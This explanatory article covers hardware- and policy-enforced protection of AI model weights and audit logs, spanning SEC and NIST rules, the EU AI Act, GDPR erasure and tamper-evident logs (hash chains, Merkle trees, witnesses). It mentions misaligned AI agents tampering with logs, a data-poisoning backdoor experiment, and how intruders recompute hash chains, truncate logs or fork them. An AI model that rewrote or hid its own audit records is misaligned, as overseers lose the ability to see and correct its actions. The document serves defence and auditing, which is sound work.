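# Hardware-enforced and policy-enforced immutability of AI model weights and audit records

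## What is protected, from whom, and what enforces it

In computing, data are immutable if nothing can change them once they are written. Little stored data strictly meets that definition, because most disks, memory chips and cloud storage are rewritable. Engineers and vendors usually use the term for rewritable data that a circuit, storage software or a company policy protects from changes. People who build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems apply it particularly to the weights of a trained model and the records of what a system and its operators did.

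A model's weights are the numerical parameters, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Weights are frozen if they are meant to stay unchanged while the model is in use. An audit record is any stored account of what a system or its operators did, including logs, approvals and evaluation results. Protection for either is hardware-enforced if the storage medium or a circuit blocks the write, regardless of which software attempts it. It is policy-enforced if the write is possible and only a permission, a procedure or an instruction forbids it. The statement that a log "cannot be altered" could refer to either kind of protection.

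### Weights and logs

A weight file is final once training ends and a program writes it. Every copy should then be identical to the first, so one short reference value is enough to check any of them. A log keeps growing while the system runs, so a check value computed at noon will not match the file at one o'clock, even if nobody has touched the older lines. A popular model's file may also sit on thousands of disks, while the newest line of a log often exists in only one place, and nobody can recompute it if it disappears.

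*Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom et al., 2020), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines integrity as the property that nobody has altered data without authorisation in storage, during processing or in transit. It counts insertion and deletion as attacks along with modification, and deletion is probably the most tempting attack on a log. The people with the most access to a log are often those whose actions it covers. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards for US federal systems, warns that privileged users who are under audit may stop the logging or modify the records.

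Tampering with model weights has had less attention than theft, perhaps partly because an operator normally wants its own weights intact. Banerjee and Aarne argue in *AI Integrity* (2026) that defenders have a published threat model and framework for weight theft but nothing equivalent for secret changes to weights.

### Hash, signature, administrator, firmware

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 32 bytes from a file of any length, and flipping one bit of the file changes about half of the output bits. Nobody has found a practical way to build a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. But a hash stored beside the file is weak protection, because anyone who can rewrite the file can probably rewrite the hash too.

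A digital signature deals with that weakness. The signer combines the hash with a secret key, and anyone who holds the matching public key can check the result. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, a signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. It doesn't show whether anyone changed the file before it was signed.

The administrator is whoever holds the highest privileges on a system (root, or the superuser, on Linux). That can be an authorized person, an intruder with a stolen password, or an AI agent (a program in which a model chooses and carries out actions) started with those privileges. The operating system checks a process's privileges but cannot check whose intentions the process carries out.

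Firmware is the software stored inside a device that runs the device, such as the code a disk drive uses to read and write data. NIST defines firmware as programs and data that cannot be modified while they run, typically because they are stored in read-only memory. Many current devices instead keep their firmware in rewritable flash memory, where preventing modification depends on a lock.

### Preventing, detecting, recovering

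A safeguard can prevent a change, detect it afterwards, or recover the original. NIST's *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* treats these as separate functions, and few safeguards perform more than one. A write-once disc prevents rewriting but provides no second copy if a fire destroys it. A hash detects a change but can't restore the file. A backup allows recovery, but if it differs from the working copy, a trusted hash or a third copy is needed to identify the original.

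Tamper-evident storage detects tampering but does not prevent it. The 2026 paper *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* uses the term for records in which later modifications, deletions and gaps can be detected, and each entry specifies an identity, a decision point and a time boundary.

Encryption alone achieves none of the three aims. *Tessera* (2026), a design for streaming encrypted weights into the AI chips of small devices, uses a cipher mode (AES-CTR) that combines each bit of the data with one bit of a secret keystream. Someone without the key can therefore flip a bit in the decrypted weights by flipping the same bit in the encrypted ones, and the chip keeps computing with the wrong value. *Tessera* lists this as a security-critical gap and sketches a tree of hashes as the remedy.

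### The range of enforcement

The strongest protection is a medium that nobody, including its owner, can rewrite. The usual example of such a "write once, read many" (WORM) medium is a recordable CD. A laser burns marks into a layer of dye, and no drive can restore the dye. An attacker can still break the disc or replace it with another. Someone can also add a newer version of a file, under the same name, to a free part of the disc. A computer will then show the new version, although the old bytes are still there. For weights, *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (Li, 2025) proposes a chip whose metal wiring encodes the model, whereas current processors treat weights as changeable data.

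A write lock blocks writes to otherwise rewritable memory, either until a reset or permanently. Chromebooks, Google's ChromeOS laptops, have one for their firmware. Chromium's *Firmware / EC write protection* explains that registers on the flash chip mark a region as read-only, and software normally cannot change those registers while a particular pin on the chip carries the write-protect signal. For years a screw inside the case controlled the signal, so anyone could lift the lock by opening the laptop and removing the screw, but nobody could do it over a network. Newer devices have moved away from the screw, according to Chromium's *Write protection*. NIST distinguishes such locks from recordable discs, and describes tape cartridges and USB drives with a protection switch as "write-protected but not write-once media". The US securities regulator has also had to make this distinction for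 brokers' records.

In a retention lock, storage software blocks requests to change or delete an item until a set date. The typical case is an object-locked bucket, a container in cloud storage. Some locks let a specially privileged customer account override the date, while the strictest allow no customer account to do so. But the provider keeps the data on ordinary rewritable disks, and its engineers could in principle change the code that enforces the lock. The lock therefore restricts customers almost as firmly as hardware would, but for the provider it is still a policy.

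A permission is weaker, because the administrator of the same machine can withdraw it. Linux, for example, has an "immutable" file flag. According to *chattr(1)*, the manual page for the command that sets it, nobody can delete or rename a file with this flag or open it for writing. A related flag allows only additions at the end of a file, and Ubuntu's manual notes that this restriction applies even to the superuser. But the superuser can clear either flag with one short command, and so can any process with the relevant privilege. Also, a program that already had the file open for writing when somebody set the flag can keep writing to it.

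A written instruction relies on compliance, because no technical control blocks the change. A company procedure may forbid staff to alter approved weights, or an AI agent's prompt may tell it to leave the log directory alone. Staff and agents can ignore such instructions, and an agent may also misread them. Requiring more than one person to approve an action can make a procedure somewhat stronger. NIST describes dual authorisation, in which two people must approve the deletion of audit records, and advises organisations to rotate the duty to reduce the risk of collusion.

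### Six threats

- A user or an AI agent with limited rights changes whatever those rights happen to reach. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents log to a simple text file, which a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite.

- An administrator clears flags, stops the logging service or rewrites files. Banerjee and Aarne count employees with legitimate access among the likely attackers, and also AI agents whose goals have come apart from those of their developers.

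- The operator or the storage provider itself makes the change. Senior executives often have authority to override security controls, as Banerjee and Aarne observe, and can present unusual access as a business need.

- Somebody with physical access opens the case or takes the drive, or a hardware fault alters data without anybody's intention.

- The content is false or missing at the time of writing. A lock then preserves the falsehood.

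- Substitution leaves the protected item intact and makes the system use another in its place.

Attackers can combine these. An intruder who has gained administrator access may leave a locked weight file alone and edit the configuration line that names the file to load.

Immutability protects least against content that is already false when it is written, and for weights this may be the most serious threat. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main route for an attack. They cite an experiment by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, in which 250 malicious documents were enough to implant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for unwanted behaviour) in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The file from such a training run is exactly what the developer's software produced, so its hash will always match.

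### The life of a 14 GB weight file

A model with 7 billion parameters, well inside that range, has 14 GB of weights at 2 bytes per parameter.

The weights change at every step of training, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable reference hash, and an unauthorised change can pass for an ordinary update. They expect crude tampering, such as setting weights to zero or adding noise, to show up quickly because developers routinely save snapshots and record the model's error at each one, but poisoned data would not cause a sudden jump in that error.

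When training ends, a program writes the file and computes its hash, and someone may sign it. If someone alters the file after it is written but before it is hashed, the altered file gets a valid hash. The file then goes into storage, where all the barriers described above are available and the main concern is an administrator or the storage provider. Engineers often convert the file too, for example by rounding each parameter to 4 bits, which shrinks it to 3.5 GB. This change is legitimate, but it produces a new file with a new hash that the original signature does not cover, so someone has to vouch for the conversion separately.

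If a program hashes the file, closes it and opens it again to load it, an attacker can also swap the file in between. Linux can close this gap with fs-verity, which makes a file unwritable and checks all data against a hash as programs read it. The file system divides the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of hashes until one remains. With blocks of 4,096 bytes and hashes of 32 bytes, a 14 GB file has about 3.4 million blocks, and checking any one of them takes five short hash computations instead of a pass through the whole file. An administrator can still put a different file, with its own valid hash, under the same name, so something outside the file system must hold the expected hash.

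In a typical service, according to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), the serving software copies the weights from the host computer's memory into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) at start-up. They stay there while the service runs, and the GPU reads them on every pass through the model. The serving software never modifies them, and no other program has a reason to, but the memory itself is rewritable. Because of their size, the weights have to sit in ordinary memory chips, where an attacker can flip bits (*BARE-AI*, 2026). Locks on the stored file do not protect this copy. The cloud company usually owns the hardware, so the model's developer cannot inspect it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend periodic checks that the model in service matches the reference hash, preferably through a hardware-enforced channel.

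Substitution is easiest when the operator is replacing a model and expects the weights to change. Someone redirects the service to the new version, which may mean changing one line in a configuration file, and the old file remains in storage, perhaps still locked. An attacker could use this redirection to deploy a poisoned model, or an older version with a valid signature and a known flaw. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise each deployment, an independent check that the deployed model is the authorised one, and a log entry that names who approved it.

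### The life of one log line

When an AI agent deletes a customer's file, the audit record should include the time, the agent, the file and the permission under which the agent acted.

NIST expects authorised staff to be able to change which events a system logs, for instance to save resources, so a deletion can go unrecorded even if no one alters the log. If the agent writes its own log entry, the entry may be wrong. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assigns logging to the surrounding infrastructure, which must commit a record to append-only storage before it lets an action run. Every executed action then has a record, provided that all actions pass through that infrastructure. This record shows only what the system was about to do, so a second entry is needed to show whether the deletion succeeded.

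The line is next held in the logging program's memory and then in a file on the same machine. An intruder with administrator rights can reach it in both places, and a crash can lose anything not yet written to disk. NIST therefore recommends keeping audit records on a physically different system, and also on one with a different operating system, so that a single vulnerability does not expose both. Whoever controls the first machine can still drop or alter the line before it arrives there. NIST's requirement for write-once media explicitly does not cover records before they reach the audit trail.

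An archived log line may be stored on a write-once disc or under a retention lock. It may also be part of a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system that decides which actions an agent may take, acknowledges that someone with enough privilege can rewrite the system's whole chain consistently. Only a copy of the latest hash kept in outside storage, such as an object-locked bucket, would then expose the rewrite.

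Once the retention date passes, deleting a record is legitimate. For records that have to last longer, NIST suggests converting old formats to newer ones so that people can still read them. A converted record no longer matches its original hash, so the archivist has to keep the old bytes as well or get someone to sign the new ones.

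## Record-keeping rules from 1997 to the EU AI Act

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had to decide what counts as an unalterable electronic record long before AI developers faced the question. It supervises broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists the records these firms must make, such as order tickets, trade confirmations and ledgers, and Rule 17a-4 governs how and for how long they must keep them. Firms must keep many records, including communications about their business, for three years, and some for longer. According to the SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003), these records are its primary means of monitoring whether firms comply with securities law. But the firms store the records themselves, so a dishonest firm has both a motive and an opportunity to change them.

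### The 1997 standard

The SEC had permitted microfilm since 1970. In June 1993 its staff let brokers start using optical disks, under conditions, and in July the SEC proposed adding that permission to Rule 17a-4. FINRA's *Notice To Members 93-47*, a circular to brokerage firms from the same year, lists the conditions. One was that the disks had to preserve records exclusively in a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable format", a phrase that later went into the rule.

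The proposal described a laser that burns a pattern into a metallic film on the disk. The SEC received 13 comment letters. Several commenters pointed out that optical disks could be written in other ways, and a few asked the SEC to allow other media, such as optical tape. The SEC (1997) dropped the named technology from the final rule, paragraph (f) of Rule 17a-4, which took effect in April 1997 and let a broker use any digital storage medium or system that kept records exclusively in a non-rewriteable, non-erasable format.

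The rule required a broker to give at least 90 days' notice before using anything other than optical disks, and to put serial numbers on its units of storage. The SEC (2022) later acknowledged that it had meant the rule to be technology-neutral but had modeled it on optical disks.

The rule had other conditions, partly to guard against lost disks and owners who refused to hand them over. The storage system had to check automatically that it had recorded the data accurately. The broker had to store a duplicate separately, index both copies, and keep a log of who entered or changed records. Reading a record needed no log entry, since a reader could not alter it. An outside party with access to the system had to promise in writing to download the records for the SEC if the broker failed to.

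The SEC also worried that records could be forged before they were stored. Altered handwriting on an order ticket is harder to detect in an image than on the original paper, and a write-once disk would preserve the forged version. The SEC accepted this risk because microfilm had the same weakness and the agency's experience with microfilm had generally been good. It reserved the right to revisit the question if abuses appeared.

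### The May 2003 interpretation

By 2003, vendors were offering brokers magnetic-disk storage systems, which are ordinarily rewritable. Brokers asked the SEC whether the rule limited them to CDs, DVDs and similar media. The question had become more important to the SEC because some brokers had recently deleted emails. The SEC published its interpretation on May 7, 2003, and most later arguments about "WORM-compliant" storage stem from it.

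Optical media complied easily because writing to them is permanent. The magnetic systems relied on what the SEC called integrated hardware and software codes. A typical system stores an expiry date with each record and blocks any change or deletion before that date. The codes are built into the system, and nobody can turn them off. After the expiry date, the owner may delete the record and reuse the space.

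The SEC accepted retention locks as legally equivalent to disks that can never be rewritten. In 1997 it had deliberately set a standard rather than prescribing a technology, so systems could comply by other means. Brokers also had to keep records only for a limited time, so the protection did not need to last longer.

The SEC did not accept systems that "only mitigate the risk" of overwriting or deletion, such as those that relied on passwords, authentication and approval policies, or other "extrinsic" security controls. Anyone who has a password, or gets around it, can still change the record, so such a system was non-compliant even if the broker managed its passwords well.

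The interpretation also covers fingerprints computed from a record's content, now called hashes. If someone changes the price on a broker's order ticket from $41.20 to $41.50, the stored hash no longer matches, so an investigator can tell that the ticket was altered but not what price the customer paid. The SEC objected that the original record, which a regulator needs to reconstruct a trade, would not survive.

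The SEC thus distinguished controls inside the storage system from controls around it, rather than hardware from software. This matters most when someone has physical access to the storage. If a technician moves a magnetic disk from the protected system to an ordinary computer, the integrated codes no longer run and the disk becomes rewritable again, whereas a recordable CD stays write-once in any computer.

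The claim that nobody could turn the codes off was also hard to verify. The interpretation attributes it to brokers and vendors and includes no test for it. Under the 1997 rule, a broker gave its examining authority a statement that the storage met the conditions, and either the broker or the vendor could write that statement.

The interpretation includes advice on configuring a retention lock, much of which would also suit AI logs. Senior management should approve the settings. If a record arrives without a retention period, the system should keep it permanently by default, since a lock with no date would otherwise protect nothing. The system must also be able to keep records beyond the normal period, for example after a subpoena. Otherwise, a lock could expire during an investigation, when somebody may have a reason to delete the evidence.

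In 2019 the SEC confirmed that software could satisfy Rule 17a-4 without special storage hardware, provided it prevented records from being overwritten, erased or altered for the whole retention period. Cloud companies now sell object storage as meeting the rule.

### The audit trail accepted since 2023

In 2017 a group of trade associations petitioned the SEC to replace the WORM requirement. They complained that brokers had to keep two sets of records, and the SEC largely agreed. Brokers used one system for daily business, which was easy to search and changed with every transaction. They also kept static snapshots in a WORM system, which many firms maintained only because the rule required it. Even examiners usually asked for data from the business system. The SEC (2022) acknowledged this but said its staff would ask for the WORM copy if they suspected that someone had altered records.

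The other argument was cost. The SEC used the petitioners' estimate that a WORM system cost a large broker $10 million to build and $1.2 million a year to maintain. For a system with an audit trail, it estimated exactly a tenth of each, $1 million and $120,000. These figures warrant some caution because the higher ones came from associations lobbying against the requirement and the lower ones look like a rough guess. The SEC nevertheless expected no broker to build a new WORM system.

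In October 2022 it therefore adopted an alternative. A broker may still use non-rewriteable storage, but it may instead let people change or delete records, provided the system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. According to the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), the trail must contain:

- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it;
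- the date and time of each action that created, modified or deleted the record;
- the identity of the individual who did so, if applicable;
- whatever else is needed to keep the record authentic and reliable and to recreate the original.

The amendment took effect on January 3, 2023, and brokers had to comply from May 3. The SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025) shows that the alternative was still part of the rule when the SEC renewed its paperwork clearance.

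The SEC added the words "if applicable" after a commenter in the public consultation pointed out that the actor is often an automated process. In response, the SEC made the trail cover automated actions but required an individual's identity only where there is one. If a broker's AI agent edited a trade record, the trail would have to show the edit and its time. The rule does not explicitly require the trail to show which model made the edit or who started the agent.

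The SEC also dropped a proposed requirement to recreate every intermediate version of a record. The audit trail has to cover only records that the rules require, not drafts. For example, brokers must keep a daily list of their transactions, but they may update the underlying data throughout the day without recording each update in the trail.

Some firms wanted the SEC to go further and copy the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the derivatives regulator, which requires only "appropriate systems and controls" for authentic and reliable records. The SEC refused because that standard describes a system's design rather than a result. With WORM or an audit trail, an examiner can test whether the firm can produce a changed or deleted record in its original form. SEC commissioner Hester Peirce preferred the CFTC's approach. FTF News reported her fear that "audit trail is to 2022 what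 WORM was to 1997", meaning that the SEC had again tied its rule to the technology of the day.

The SEC designed the audit-trail alternative to give "the same level of protection" as WORM. It seems to do so against honest mistakes and ordinary edits, but its protection against an administrator who wants to deceive is doubtful. Suppose a broker records the sale of 500 shares, and someone later changes the figure to 300. A write-once disk still holds the original figure. An audit-trail system shows 300 in the current record and keeps the change and the means to restore 500 in the trail. If the person who changed the figure can also edit the trail, they can remove both the evidence of the change and the original figure.

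The rule requires the audit trail to be kept in a way that "maintains security, signatures, and data", but does not explicitly require the trail itself to be non-rewriteable. A broker could comply by using a retention lock or cryptographic links between entries, but might also argue that passwords and approval procedures are enough. The trail would then be protected by the same controls that the SEC rejected in 2003 as protection for records. Testing whether a changed record can be restored would not reveal this weakness, because an examiner would normally test a record whose trail was intact.

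A broker that moves everything to an audit-trail system also gives up the separate WORM copy that SEC staff would have requested if they suspected alteration. The rule still requires a backup system or other redundancy, but the backup may use the audit-trail method too. In exchange, brokers gain convenience. In the SEC's *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*, then-chair Gary Gensler compared the old requirement to burning a CD and argued that firms already using audit trails should not have to keep separate WORM records. That trade is reasonable for a firm whose records change all day. The SEC suggested that WORM may still suit records such as emails, which have no legitimate reason to change once sent. Most AI logs are more like emails than account balances in this respect.

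Many brokers store their records on a cloud provider's servers, so the 2022 amendment also lets the provider file a promise not to obstruct the SEC's access to those records. SEC rules also bar contracts that let a provider withhold or delete records in a payment dispute. These provisions address access and commercial pressure, but not the risk that a provider's engineer quietly changes a record.

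### NIST's controls for records and programs

NIST's catalogue of safeguards, SP 800-53, requires less of every system than the SEC does, but it includes a stricter option. Under control AU-9 in Revision 5, first published in 2020, an organisation must protect audit information and logging tools from unauthorised access, modification and deletion, and alert designated staff when it detects any of these. An important limit is that the organisation itself decides what its administrators are authorised to do.

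The stricter option, enhancement AU-9(1), reads: "Write audit trails to hardware-enforced, write-once media." NIST's examples are recordable CDs, DVDs and Blu-ray discs. The magnetic systems that the SEC accepted in 2003 would probably fail this test, since the disk remains rewritable. But few organisations have to meet it. NIST's three baselines, its standard selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, include AU-9 but omit AU-9(1). For high-impact systems, NIST instead selects cryptographic protection and storage on a physically separate system.

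SC-34, on non-modifiable executable programs, applies the same idea to software. The organisation must load and run the operating environment and designated applications from hardware-enforced, read-only media on the system components it chooses. NIST accepts reprogrammable memory if the organisation protects the contents before installation and reliable hardware protection prevents anyone from reprogramming the chip while it is installed. A write lock can therefore be enough for a program, although it is not enough for an audit trail under AU-9(1). A further enhancement removes writable storage that keeps its contents after a restart, so that an intruder has nowhere to leave malicious code.

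No baseline includes SC-34 either, and it is worded to cover programs, whereas model weights are data that a program loads. An organisation could therefore satisfy the control by running its serving software from read-only media, while leaving the weights on an ordinary disk. To cover the weights, it would have to choose to extend the requirement to them. NIST's August 2025 release of the catalogue mainly concerned software updates and patches.

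### Logging under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 contains a logging duty written specifically for AI. It applies to high-risk systems, a legal category that includes many systems for recruitment, credit scoring and border control, as well as AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. Article 12 requires such a system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs have to cover events relevant to three purposes:

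- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification;
- helping the provider, usually the developer, to monitor the system once it is on the market;
- helping the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor its operation.

The Act leaves providers to decide most of what their logs contain. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must at least show when each use began and ended, which reference database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and which people verified the result. The Act has no comparable list for recruitment systems, so their providers have to work out which events are relevant, and two providers could reasonably reach different answers.

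Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control, and Article 26 places the same duty on deployers. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The six-month minimum is shorter than the SEC's three years, and a job applicant rejected by a system may not discover a pattern of bias until after the logs have been deleted. Article 18 requires providers to keep technical documentation, another audit record that includes test results, available to authorities for ten years after placing the system on the market.

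None of these articles requires immutable logs. They do not mention write-once media, hashes or audit trails of changes, and they do not forbid the provider's administrators to edit a log file. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance, but it does little to stop an operator from rewriting its own records, which is the threat the SEC was concerned about from the start. An operator that altered logs before giving them to an authority would probably break other duties, such as the duty to supply correct information, but any penalty would come only after the logs had been altered.

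The Act comes closest to requiring immutability in its rules on serious incidents. Under Article 73, a provider investigating such an incident must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. For a model, this could mean keeping the weights as they were at the time of the incident. The Act does not require a technical lock to enforce this.

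None of the Act's logging duties for high-risk AI applies yet, so companies that keep logs for Article 12 today are doing so in preparation. The duties were due to take effect in August 2026 for most uses on the Act's high-risk list, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, have been drafting a technical standard for AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970. They circulated it as a draft international standard in 2025, and ISO's online catalogue lists its current stage. It could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. Under the AI Act, however, following the standard would give a provider a legal presumption of compliance only if it became a European standard and the European Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

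### Fixed records and the right to erasure

Unlike these record-keeping rules, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, can require organisations to delete data. Article 17 gives people the right to have an organisation erase their personal data in certain cases, such as when it no longer needs the data or when they withdraw the consent it relied on. A separate principle forbids organisations to keep personal data in identifiable form for longer than they need it. An AI agent's log can easily contain a customer's name, a complaint about an illness or a whole conversation. If the log is on a write-once disc, the organisation cannot remove one customer's lines without destroying the disc. The SEC's audit trail presents the same problem because it is designed to make deleted data recoverable.

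The simplest reason to refuse erasure is that the law requires the record. Article 17 of the GDPR exempts data that an organisation must process to comply with a legal obligation, as well as data it needs for legal claims. The obligation must come from EU or member state law, so a broker operating in Europe cannot rely solely on Rule 17a-4, which is American law. The AI Act's duty to keep logs for at least six months qualifies, but the Act allows data protection law to provide otherwise. An organisation that locks every log for ten years needs a separate reason to keep them beyond six months.

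An organisation can match the lock to the retention period it can justify. This works badly if a single file mixes entries that need different periods. The strictest retention locks also cannot be shortened, so an organisation that discovers after a month that it has been logging medical details by mistake would have to keep them for the rest of the term.

Another common answer is to keep personal data out of the fixed log. The log contains a random reference number, and an ordinary database links the number to the customer. When the customer asks for erasure, the organisation deletes the database entry and leaves the log alone. The log is then weaker evidence, because nobody can tell whom the action affected. Free text is also hard to clean, because a prompt may identify a person through details that no filter recognises.

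Some designs store a hash of the personal data instead of the data. The hash gives weak protection when there are few possible inputs. A computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try all 10 billion ten-digit telephone numbers in ten seconds and find the one that matches. Adding a long random secret to each number before hashing prevents this search, provided the organisation keeps the secret elsewhere and deletes it on request.

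An organisation can keep the full text by encrypting each customer's entries with a separate key, writing the encrypted entries to immutable storage, and storing the keys in a system that allows deletion. Destroying a key makes that customer's entries unreadable without changing the log or any hash computed over it. Engineers call this crypto-shredding. It fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup, and it may fail decades later if someone breaks the cipher. Lawyers can also dispute whether unreadable data count as erased.

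Crypto-shredding also reintroduces the threat that the immutable log was meant to stop. Anyone who controls the keys can make records unreadable, so an administrator who wants to hide an agent's actions can delete a key and call it a privacy request. The organisation can require two people to approve each deletion and record the approvals in a log that contains no personal data. Both measures are policies governing access to the keys, which are the only part of the system that can still be erased.

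Frozen weights can raise the same conflict if a model has memorised personal data from its training set. Removing the data means changing parameters or retraining the model, and either produces a new file with a new hash. The old file, which still contains the personal data, may remain under a retention lock in the archive.

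## Tamper-evident logs from the 1990s to AI agent recorders

The SEC's audit-trail alternative does not specify how a broker should protect the trail itself on rewritable disks. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the 1990s. Their methods make a log tamper-evident, and several recorders for AI agents published in 2026 use these methods.

### Hash chains

If mᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the hash stored with the entry before it, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256, a hash chain stores with entry i the hash

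hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ mᵢ)

where ‖ joins the two pieces end to end. The first entry uses a fixed starting value, usually zeros. Each hash therefore depends on every entry up to that point.

The log below records an AI agent's work in four entries. Its four-character hashes are invented, and a real SHA-256 hash has 64 characters. An intruder changes "deletes" to "copies" in the third entry.

| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Hash recomputed after the edit |
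|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00 agent 7 starts task 12 | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:02 agent 7 reads clients.csv | b940 | b940 |
| 3 | 09:03 agent 7 deletes clients.csv | 15fa | 9a33 |
| 4 | 09:05 agent 7 closes task 12 | e2d7 | 4c08 |

If the intruder changes only the text, a reader who recomputes the third hash gets 9a33 but finds 15fa in the file. If the intruder replaces 15fa with 9a33, the third entry passes the check and the fourth fails, because e2d7 depends on 15fa. Replacing e2d7 with 4c08 makes the whole file consistent again. A hash function has no secret key, so anyone with write access can do this. An ordinary computer can recompute the hashes for a million short entries in around a second.

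Only an outside copy of the original final hash, e2d7, can then reveal the edit. One comparison with that copy detects a change to any of the four entries.

A hash chain is weakest at its end. If an intruder deletes the last two entries of a four-entry log, the first two still form a valid chain. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a variant in which each entry carries only the hash of its predecessor. They edited or deleted one entry at each of ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. They detected the change at nine positions but not at the last entry, which has no successor. Their 90% detection rate depends on the choice of positions, since 9,999 of the 10,000 entries have a successor.

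### Forward integrity

A secret key makes the hashes harder to recompute. The logging program can store each entry with a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that depends on both the key and the text. But the program needs the key to write entries, so an intruder who takes over the machine also gets the key.

Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee proposed a remedy in 1997, and Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey described a similar scheme in 1998. After each entry, the program hashes the current key to get the next one, kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ), and deletes the old key. A trusted party elsewhere keeps the first key and computes the others from it to check the log.

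Suppose an intruder breaks in just after entry 1,000, when the machine holds key 1,001. Nobody has a practical way to run a hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover key 1,000 or any earlier key, and cannot forge the entries those keys protect. Bellare and Yee called this property forward integrity.

Forward integrity depends on the program deleting its old keys. A backup or a saved copy of a virtual machine may still contain an old key, from which an intruder can compute every later one. Forward integrity also doesn't protect against an operator who generated the first key and kept a copy.

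After the break-in, the intruder has the current key and can write any entry. Bindschaedler and colleagues adopt this limit from Schneier and Kelsey for their recorder, so they guarantee only the entries written before an intruder takes control of the machine.

The intruder can also cut off the end of the log. Removing entries 990 to 1,000 leaves a valid log of 989 entries, but the intruder can't add to it, because a valid new entry 990 would need a key that the program has already deleted. A collector that expects a routine entry every minute would detect that entries had stopped, but a reader who doesn't know how many entries to expect would miss the deletion.

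### Merkle trees

Proving that a long hash chain contains an early entry is slow because the reader has to work through every later entry to reach the final hash. A Merkle tree, the kind of hash tree that fs-verity builds over a file, shortens the proof. In a log, the tree covers the entries, and its top hash is called the root.

If the four entries above have the hashes a, b, c and d, the root is H(H(a‖b) ‖ H(c‖d)). To prove that the third entry is in the log, the keeper supplies d and H(a‖b). The reader hashes the entry to get c, computes H(c‖d), hashes H(a‖b) together with that value, and compares the result with the root. The proof needs one hash for each level of the tree. A million entries need 20 levels (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), so the proof takes about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

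Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed this kind of log in 2009. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) cites their result that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 KB of proof. Zhang's recorder for AI agents, PunkGo, produces proofs of 448 bytes for a log of 10,000 entries, which matches the predicted 14 hashes.

The tree also allows a consistency proof, which shows that today's log begins with exactly the entries in yesterday's log. The root changes with every addition, so a reader can't tell from a changed root alone whether the keeper added entries or rewrote old ones. With a consistency proof, the reader can keep yesterday's root and check a small number of hashes instead of downloading the whole log.

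Some ways of building a Merkle tree can undermine its tamper evidence. Many programs repeat the last hash when a level has an odd number of hashes, so a log with the entries a, b, c has the same root as one with a, b, c, c. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) prevents this by signing the number of entries together with the root.

The best-known logs of this kind belong to Certificate Transparency, a system that Google engineers specified in 2013. It publicly records website certificates, the signed statements that browsers use to check which cryptographic key belongs to which site. Site owners can search the logs for wrongly issued certificates.

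### Why a log needs a witness

An operator can keep two versions of the same log. It might show its auditor a version in which the agent deleted the client file, and show the client one in which the agent copied it. Each version has valid hashes and a valid tree, so neither reader can detect the deception alone. Bindschaedler and colleagues forked a log in this way at ten positions, and checking the hash chain and the tree exposed none of the forks.

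A witness is a party outside the operator's control that keeps a record of the log's state. It needs to store only the number of entries and the latest hash or root, so confidential records can stay with the operator. The auditor and the client each compare their copy of the log with the witness's values, and if their copies differ, at least one of them will find a mismatch. The witness should ask for a consistency proof before it accepts a new root. Otherwise the operator could rewrite earlier entries and register the new version as ordinary growth.

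Storing the Merkle root outside the machine also helps detect changes to the last entry. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, adding a Merkle tree raised detection of edits and deletions from 90% to 100%, because the altered last entry no longer matched the hash in the finished tree. But an intruder who controlled the machine could rebuild the tree too, and then only a root already stored elsewhere would expose the edit.

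The choice of witness depends on who has to be convinced. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness run by the log's own keeper proves nothing to a customer. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating harm caused by groups of agents, describes a harder case in which agents from several organisations work together, no organisation holds the whole record, and the evidence comes from the systems under suspicion.

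Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a database that many independent computers copy and extend under common rules. For internal audits, they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient, and two companies that already trust the same auditor may find a timestamping service or a transparency log cheaper. A blockchain is more useful when the parties never agreed on whom to trust. The blockchain stores only a 32-byte root for each batch of entries and a pointer to the previous one. If the operator loses the entries, the root still proves that a log existed but not what it contained.

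### Recorders for AI agents

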